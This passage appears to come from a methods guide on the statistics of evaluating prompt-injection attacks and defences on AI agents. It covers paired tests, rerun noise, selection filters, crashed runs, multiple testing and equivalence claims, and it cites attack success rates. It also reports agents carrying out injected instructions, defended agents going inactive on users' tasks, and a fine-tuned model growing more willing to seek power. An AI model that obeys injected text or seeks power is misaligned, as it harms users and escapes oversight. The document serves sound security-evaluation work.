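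Many evaluators use an existing benchmark and can't add tasks. With *AgentDojo*'s 97 user tasks and the same variances, going from one run per arm to five lowers the smallest detectable effect from 11.7 to 6.8 points. More reruns can't bring it below 4.9, because the task noise remains. Detecting a 3-point effect would take at least 262 tasks. These limits apply to claims about new tasks, since V_task drops out of the formula when a claim covers only these 97.

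### Where to put the reruns

Reruns are wasted on tasks that always end the same way. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports repeated runs for 733 combinations of model and task, and in 86.6% of them all the runs gave the same result. Most of the variation came from eight tasks on which the agent's timing was critical, and the other 25 tasks were almost entirely repeatable. Three identical runs don't prove that a task always ends the same way, though, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will get the same result in all three runs 73% of the time.

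For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, the best number of runs for each task is proportional to the standard deviation of its outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no result. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses pilot results to predict which tasks need more runs, and keeps at least one new run for every task. Compared with equal reruns, this reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% to 33.6%, depending on the budget, across 107 combinations of benchmark and model checkpoint. In a paired experiment, the standard deviation to use is that of the difference between the clean and attacked outcomes, √(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_a(1 − p_a)). A task that never fails without the attack may therefore still need many reruns, because its outcome under attack is uncertain.

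Reruns can be worthwhile even if they barely improve the estimate, because they show how often runs of the same task disagree. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't know this from those runs alone. The paper's method runs every task once, repeats 220 randomly chosen tasks, and uses the number of disagreements to bound the error. With the same 1,100 runs, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The guarantee covers the average over the 4,400 planned runs, not performance on new tasks. For claims about a wider population of tasks, the spread of the attacked-clean differences across tasks already includes variation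 between tasks and between runs, so one attacked and one clean run per task are enough to calculate the standard error.

Finding out which tasks an attack harms takes far more reruns than estimating its average effect. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate add-on skills for agents, considers a task that succeeds half the time both with and without the skill. The skill does not harm this task, but it would appear to in 25% of pairs if the runs were independent, and in anywhere from 0% to 50% if they were coupled.

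With three independent runs per arm, the attacked average is below the clean average 34% of the time on such a task, so an evaluator who counts every lower average as harm would report more false harm than with single runs. Confirming a drop from 80% to 60% on one task with 80% power takes about 79 runs per arm, by the formula for independent samples. A drop from 75% to 25% takes about 12.

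## Common mistakes and how far they mislead

Readers can't tell from published completion and attack success rates whether the analysis behind them was sound. Common mistakes can hide real effects or produce false ones, but the size of the error is usually easy to calculate.

### Unpaired tests on paired runs

In the 100-task example, the agent completed 80 tasks in the clean arm and 70 in the attacked arm, and the exact McNemar test gave p = 0.031. A two-proportion test on the same results gives p = 0.10, and Fisher's exact test gives about 0.14. Both of these tests are meant for two separate groups of tasks, so they allow for one arm getting harder tasks by chance, which cannot happen when both arms use the same tasks.

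Evaluators sometimes defend the unpaired two-proportion test as conservative, and it is when the outcomes are positively correlated. With the correlation of 0.55 in this example, it gives a false alarm in about 0.4% of experiments where the attack does nothing, instead of 5%. But it also misses real harm, and overlooking an attack that works is not a cautious error in a security evaluation. With 134 pairs, the unpaired test detects a 10-point drop only 46% of the time, compared with 80% for a paired test.

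The same mistake can occur in a bootstrap, even if no one chose an unpaired test. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) lists faults found in its own program for checking safety benchmarks, which compares a model's answers before and after small edits to the questions. One fault is resampling the original and edited questions separately, which breaks the pairs. In the 100-task example, that would widen the interval for the drop from [2, 18] to [−2, 22] points. The bootstrap should draw tasks at random and include both runs of each.

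Two papers from 2026 show the effect of applying unpaired tests to real data. In both, the arms used the same items, so a paired analysis was possible.

The significance table in Shah and Ozgur's study of web agents and a planted false article contains only two-proportion tests on 5,870 runs per arm, from 587 questions asked ten times each. These tests ignore the pairing, which makes them too cautious, and treat reruns as new tasks, which makes them too confident. Neither error matters for GPT-5, whose accuracy fell by 47 points. For o4-mini, which answered almost nothing correctly in either arm, the paper reports accuracy of 0.3% against 0.0% (20 correct answers against none), with p = 0.000008. If the 20 answers came from 20 different questions, a test that flips signs by question gives p = 0.000002. If they came from only two questions, it gives p = 0.5. The result is significant at the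 0.05 level only if at least six questions contributed.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested whether instructions to adopt an amoral persona make language models choose less ethical actions. Every arm used the same 30 scenarios, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Singh compared each attack with the clean arm using Welch's t-test, which is for separate groups, and describes the resulting intervals as conservative. For the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, a persona from fiction raised the average score from 0.086 to 0.155, which was not significant. If the scores in each arm have a standard deviation of 0.15, the low end of the range Singh gives for differences between scenarios, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the two arms also have a correlation of 0.5, a paired t-test gives about 0.02. We would need the scores for each scenario to know whether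 the actual paired p-value is below 0.05.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

Many readers compare two arms by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is almost certainly significant, but it can also be significant when they do. For two separate groups with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the p-value of the difference is below about 0.006. For paired runs with a correlation of 0.55, that threshold drops to about 0.00004.

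In Singh's results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the attacks raised the score by 0.180 ± 0.066 without moral training and by 0.061 ± 0.053 after training that rewarded moral reasoning. These two intervals meet at 0.114. But the difference between the two increases is 0.119, and its interval of about 0.03 to 0.20 excludes zero even if we treat the models as separate groups. The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference, using paired differences where they exist.

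### Keeping only tasks that the clean run completed

Using the same clean run both to select a task and as the task's partner in the pair causes problems. Attacking only tasks that the agent can do still seems sensible, since an attack can't break a task that fails anyway.

If a comparison keeps only the tasks that the clean run completed, the attacked runs cannot do better than the clean ones (see the section on McNemar's test). Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of completing each task and the attack does nothing. Out of 100 tasks, the clean run completes about 80, and the attacked run fails about 16 of those. This produces a false drop of 20 points with an exact p-value of 0.00003. Requiring three successful clean runs in a row would not help here, because new runs on the remaining tasks would still succeed only 80% of the time.

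The error is smaller if most tasks always end the same way. A task passes the filter with probability p, and its attacked run then fails with probability 1 − p. Averaging over tasks gives

false drop = rerun floor / (2 × clean completion rate).

In the example, the floor is 32% and the false drop is 0.32/1.6, or 20 points. With a floor of 10% and the same completion rate, the false drop is about 6 points, and on a perfectly repeatable system it is zero. An evaluator who hasn't measured the rerun noise can't tell how much of a drop comes from the filter.

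With a second clean run as the partner, both arms in the example complete about 64 of the 80 selected tasks, and the false drop disappears. An evaluator who can afford only one clean run should keep all the tasks.

Wu and colleagues use companion tasks to check an agent's skills on harmless pages. They exclude a failed attack if the agent also fails the companion task, but they keep every successful attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 tasks, and the agent can do the companion task for 48 of the other 80. The filter raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 20% to 20/68, or 29%. If the agent is just as likely to fail the companion task on tasks where the attack succeeds, applying the filter to every case would leave the ASR at 20%. Excluding only failed attacks therefore makes less capable agents look more vulnerable.

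A simple check is to count the excluded cases first as all resisted and then as all successful. The web agent Agent-E had an ASR of 20%, and Skyvern 2.0 had 42%, but the filter excluded about 39% of Agent-E's cases and 15% of Skyvern's. A rough calculation from these totals gives 12% for Agent-E and 36% for Skyvern if the excluded cases are counted as resisted, and about 51% for both if they are counted as successful. Wu and colleagues repeated their regression under extreme relabellings of this kind and found that the choice of agent program still had a significant effect overall, though this doesn't guarantee that the gap between any two particular agents would hold.

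### Several attacked attempts against one clean run

Counting a task as a success if any of several attacked attempts works inflates the attacked success rate, as the first section showed. If the attacker's goal comes about by chance in 5% of runs, five attempts per task raise the rate to 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, while a single clean run gives 5%. An attack with no effect therefore appears to add 18 percentage points. With 100 tasks, a typical result is 21 pairs in which only the attacked arm succeeds and 4 in which only the clean arm does, which gives a p-value of 0.0009.

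The distortion is even larger for task completion, because ordinary failures are common. Suppose the agent completes 80% of tasks in either arm, and the evaluator calls a task broken when any of five attacked runs fails. An attack with no effect would then appear to break 67% of tasks, compared with a 20% failure rate for a single clean run.

If a claim is about an attacker who can try five times, the clean arm needs the same number of runs, scored by the same rule. To support a claim about a single attempt, the evaluator should compare the clean rate with the average over all five attempts, not with the best one. If the attacker stops at the first success, there are no later attempts to average, so the evaluator should use only the first attempt.

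*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* combines multiple attempts with selection on the clean answer. Its ASR is the share of initially correct answers that at least one of up to ten misleading sentences turns wrong. On medical questions, the average ASR across eight commercial models rose from about 19% with the first sentence to 58% with up to ten. Part of that rise could be chance. If each initially correct answer had a 5% probability of being wrong on a plain rerun, at least one of ten reruns would be wrong for about 40% of such answers, even with no attack. A smaller experiment in the paper makes a fairer comparison by giving the attack and a neutral restatement of the evidence three attempts each on the same 200 cases. The attack succeeded 26.5 percentage points more often.

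Repeating the same text can also count as several attempts, because the agent's response may vary between runs. *SIR* compares a fixed injection with an adaptive attack that gets up to ten attempts, and argues that the difference in attempts doesn't matter because repeating a fixed injection only reproduces the same text. On Claude Opus 4.8, the fixed injection succeeded in 4% of 50 cases and the adaptive attack in 24%. If every case had a 4% chance per run, ten runs of the fixed text would succeed at least once in about 34% of cases. If two cases always succeeded and the rest never did, ten runs would still give 4%. Rerunning the fixed text would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

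An evaluator who picks the best of several attack texts for each task should rerun the chosen text. Suppose ten texts each work 10% of the time on every task. On about 65% of tasks, at least one of them will work, but the chosen text will work only 10% of the time when rerun.

### Failed and inactive runs

Agent Security Bench counts a rejected request as a failed attack, so a run in which no request reaches the model gets the best possible security score, an ASR of 0%. This happened by accident to Bounite and Iklassov in four runs, two with Gemma 3 27B and two with Qwen3.5-9B. The software they used sent two system messages in a row, which the models' message formats don't allow, and the server rejected all 400 requests in each run.

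When only some runs fail, the damage is harder to see. If a share f of attacked runs crash and the scorer counts them as resisted,

reported ASR = (1 − f) × ASR among the runs that worked.

One Mistral Nemo 12B run with markers around the user's task had 71 of its 400 cases rejected. The benchmark counted these as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, but the rate among the other 329 cases was 36.5%. Depending on how the rejected cases would have turned out, the rate over all 400 lies between 30.0% and 47.8%. These bounds are wide, but they require no assumption about why the cases were rejected.

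For task completion, the bias goes in the opposite direction. If 10% of the attacked runs crash and count as uncompleted tasks, an 80% completion rate becomes 72%, so a harmless attack appears to lower completion by 8 percentage points.

The scorer therefore needs a third verdict, "not measured", for runs that ended in a technical failure. Some failures are hard to classify. In three runs of Gemini 4 Argon, 54 cases ended when a content filter crashed the benchmark's software. Bounite and Iklassov mark these as inconclusive, which is right when evaluating how the model handles injections. But an evaluator testing the whole hosted service also wants to measure the effect of a filter that blocks the attack.

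Sometimes the attack never reaches the model. Li and colleagues wrote an edit that changed the answer labels in multiple-choice questions, but the program that built the final prompts did not apply it. On two benchmarks, 100% of the supposedly edited prompts were identical to the originals. An earlier check had found almost no such cases because it used prompts from a different part of the program. In an attack experiment, a fault like this would make a model look completely resistant. The evaluator can catch it by confirming that the attacked text appears in the prompt the model received, and by logging whether the agent reached that text.

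Scoring programs can also fail to extract an answer from a reply. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the program extracted answers from only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest as wrong. An attack that changes how an agent formats its answers could therefore look like one that makes it answer incorrectly.

In refusals and inactive runs, the agent did receive the attack but didn't carry it out. These runs belong in the ASR as failed attacks, but they can make a useless agent look secure. The warning defence lowered Mistral Nemo's ASR by about 26 points, largely by making the agent inactive. In 76 of the 110 attacks it stopped (69%), the agent called no tools and answered each step with a written plan. The share of stopped attacks with no tool calls was 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B.

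Splitting the ASR in two shows how much of a drop comes from inactivity:

ASR = share of cases where the agent acts × ASR among those cases.

For Mistral Nemo, the share of cases in which the agent acted fell from 94.6% to 40.8%, and the attack's success rate when it did act fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. If only the first had changed, the overall attack success rate (ASR) would have fallen by about 18 points. With the markers defence on Qwen3.5-9B, the whole drop in ASR came from the agent acting less often, in 44% of cases instead of 81%. When it did act, the attack worked slightly more often than before.

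A fall in the second factor from 32.8% to 11.9% doesn't prove that the defence makes an active agent safer, because the cases where a defended agent still acts may be easier or harder to attack than the rest. Task completion in clean runs is a better check on whether the agent is still useful. Under the same warning, Llama 3.1 8B's success on the users' own tasks fell from 50.5% to 17.0%.

### Testing many attacks

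The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for ten independent tests and 64% for 20. Singh's grid of models, training methods and attacks has 60 comparisons with the clean arm. If no attack worked, about three of them would still be significant by chance. Singh warns readers about this and bases the main claim on a larger experiment with 205 scenarios.

Holm's method, described in the section on McNemar's test, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even when the tests depend on each other, as they do when several attacks share one clean run. Multiplying the p-values gives the same result as lowering the limits, provided no adjusted value is smaller than the one before it. Here is an example with five attacks:

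| Attack | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | yes |
| B | 0.011 | 4 | 0.044 | yes |
| C | 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 | no |
| D | 0.035 | 2 | 0.070 | no |
| E | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 | no |

Without a correction, four attacks would have counted as effective. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by five, would leave only attack A. Any attack that counts as effective under Bonferroni also counts under Holm's method, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni.

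The correction also raises the number of discordant pairs an experiment needs. With 20 attacks, the smallest p-value must be 0.0025 or less, which takes at least ten discordant pairs in the same direction instead of six. A team that screens hundreds of attacks and will retest the promising ones may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Applied to the table, this method would keep A to D.

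The claim determines which tests to include in the correction for multiple testing. If the evaluator will announce a vulnerability whenever any of 20 attacks has a significant effect, the correction must include all 20 tests, even those left out of the paper. A single test of the average effect over all 20 attacks needs no correction if the evaluator planned it as the main result.

Correcting the p-values doesn't correct the effect estimates. Suppose 20 attacks each lower completion by 5 points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 4.1 points. The largest of the 20 estimates will average about 13 points. Kaplan saw an effect shrink on retesting after fine-tuning a model on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary test of seven traits, the model declined to seek extra resources or power about 18 points less often. Kaplan chose this trait for further study partly because its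 shift was so clear, wrote new questions for it, and found a drop of 12 points. Whoever reports the strongest attack should likewise estimate its effect from fresh runs.

### Stopping when the result is significant

An evaluator who checks the p-value as the runs come in, and stops once it falls below 0.05, has several chances to get a significant result by luck. The table shows how often this happens when the attack has no effect, assuming equally spaced checks and a sample large enough for the normal approximation.

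| Number of checks | False alarm rate at p < 0.05 | Threshold at each check that keeps the rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

The second row describes a very common case, in which the evaluator runs 100 tasks, finds nothing significant, adds another 100 and tests all 200 together. The extra data are useful, but the result has had two chances to reach significance. Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, because the experiment is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference unusually large.

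The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tasks and runs in advance and test once. If runs are expensive, the evaluator can plan a few checks and use the stricter threshold in the last column for each. If the evaluator has already added tasks or runs in response to the results, they can call the experiment exploratory and confirm the finding on fresh runs, as Bounite and Iklassov did for the defence that repeats the user's task.

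Stopping an experiment for reasons unrelated to the difference between the arms, such as reaching a spending limit, doesn't raise the false alarm rate, but looking at the results before deciding whether to increase that limit does.

### No significant difference is not robustness

An experiment that is too small, whether because of its budget or because of the sample-size shortcut in the previous section, will often find no significant difference even when the attack does harm. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a large p-value that the agent withstands the attack. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, only the clean run succeeded on five and only the attacked run succeeded on four. The p-value is 1, but the 95% interval for the drop in completion is about −5 to 7 points, so the attack could still break one task in fifteen.

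A claim of robustness needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is now that the true effect lies outside the margin, so the data have to show that it lies inside. The usual procedure is:

1. Test at the 5% level whether the effect is below the upper margin.
2. Test at the 5% level whether it is above the lower margin.
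3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side. In the example with nine discordant pairs, the drop is 1 point with a standard error of 3.0 points, and the 90% interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9. With a margin of 5 points, the evaluator can't claim equivalence. If 400 tasks gave a 20–16 split, the drop would again be 1 point, but the interval would run from −1.5 to 3.5 and the evaluator could claim equivalence.

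If only harm matters, the first test is enough, because the evaluator claims only that the attack lowers completion by less than the margin. An increase of any size is acceptable.

Equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true effect is zero, the number of pairs required for an 80% chance of success is about

required pairs = 8.57 × V_diff / margin²,

where V_diff is the variance of the paired difference. With a rerun floor of 10% and no other source of disagreement, V_diff is 0.10. A margin of 5 points then takes 343 pairs, 3 points takes 952, and 2 points takes 2,142.

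Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because afterwards they can always find a margin that contains it. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which lets readers apply their own margin. For the nine discordant pairs, this range would be 5.9 points either way. Kaplan compares these ranges with a reference of 5 points but states that this reference was not fixed before the measurements.

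A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. In Kotawala's comparison of two models on about 10,000 questions, the difference of 0.46 points was significant under two versions of McNemar's test, but its 90% interval was entirely within 1 point of zero.

Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's rate of acceptable answers to resource-seeking questions was 1.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. With reasoning off, the rate was 30 points lower. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have had good statistical grounds for reporting almost no change.

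### A reporting template

Bounite and Iklassov propose a one-page report card that lists the seeds, a hash of the benchmark's code, the rerun floor, and the shares of inconclusive and inactive runs. The template below adds the counts and decisions that readers need to check a paired comparison. Its table of outcomes comes from the 100-task example, and its other entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
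|---|---|
| Claim | effect of one fixed injection on task completion, for tasks like these |
| Model and conditions | version 0912, temperature 0.7, reasoning on, limit of 40 steps |
| Clean run | same file with a harmless comment of similar length |
| Task selection | all 100 tasks, chosen before any run |
| Attempts | one per task in each arm, order decided by coin toss |
| Completion counts | both runs 66, only clean 14, only attacked 4, neither 16 |
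| Effect on completion | drop of 10 points, 95% interval 2 to 18 |
| Test | exact McNemar, two-sided, p = 0.031 |
| Attacker's goal reached | attacked 22 of 100, clean 0 of 100 |
| Rerun floor | clean 8%, attacked 13% |
| Technical failures | attacked 2, clean 1; both runs of each pair repeated, none left unmeasured |
| Runs without any tool call | attacked 6, clean 2 |
| Clusters | none; each task has its own scenario and its own clean run |
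| Number of tests | one main test, no correction; all others labeled exploratory |
| Stopping rule | 100 pairs, fixed in advance, tested once |
| Equivalence margin | 5 points, fixed in advance; equivalence not shown |
| Data released | outcome of every run, transcripts, scoring program |
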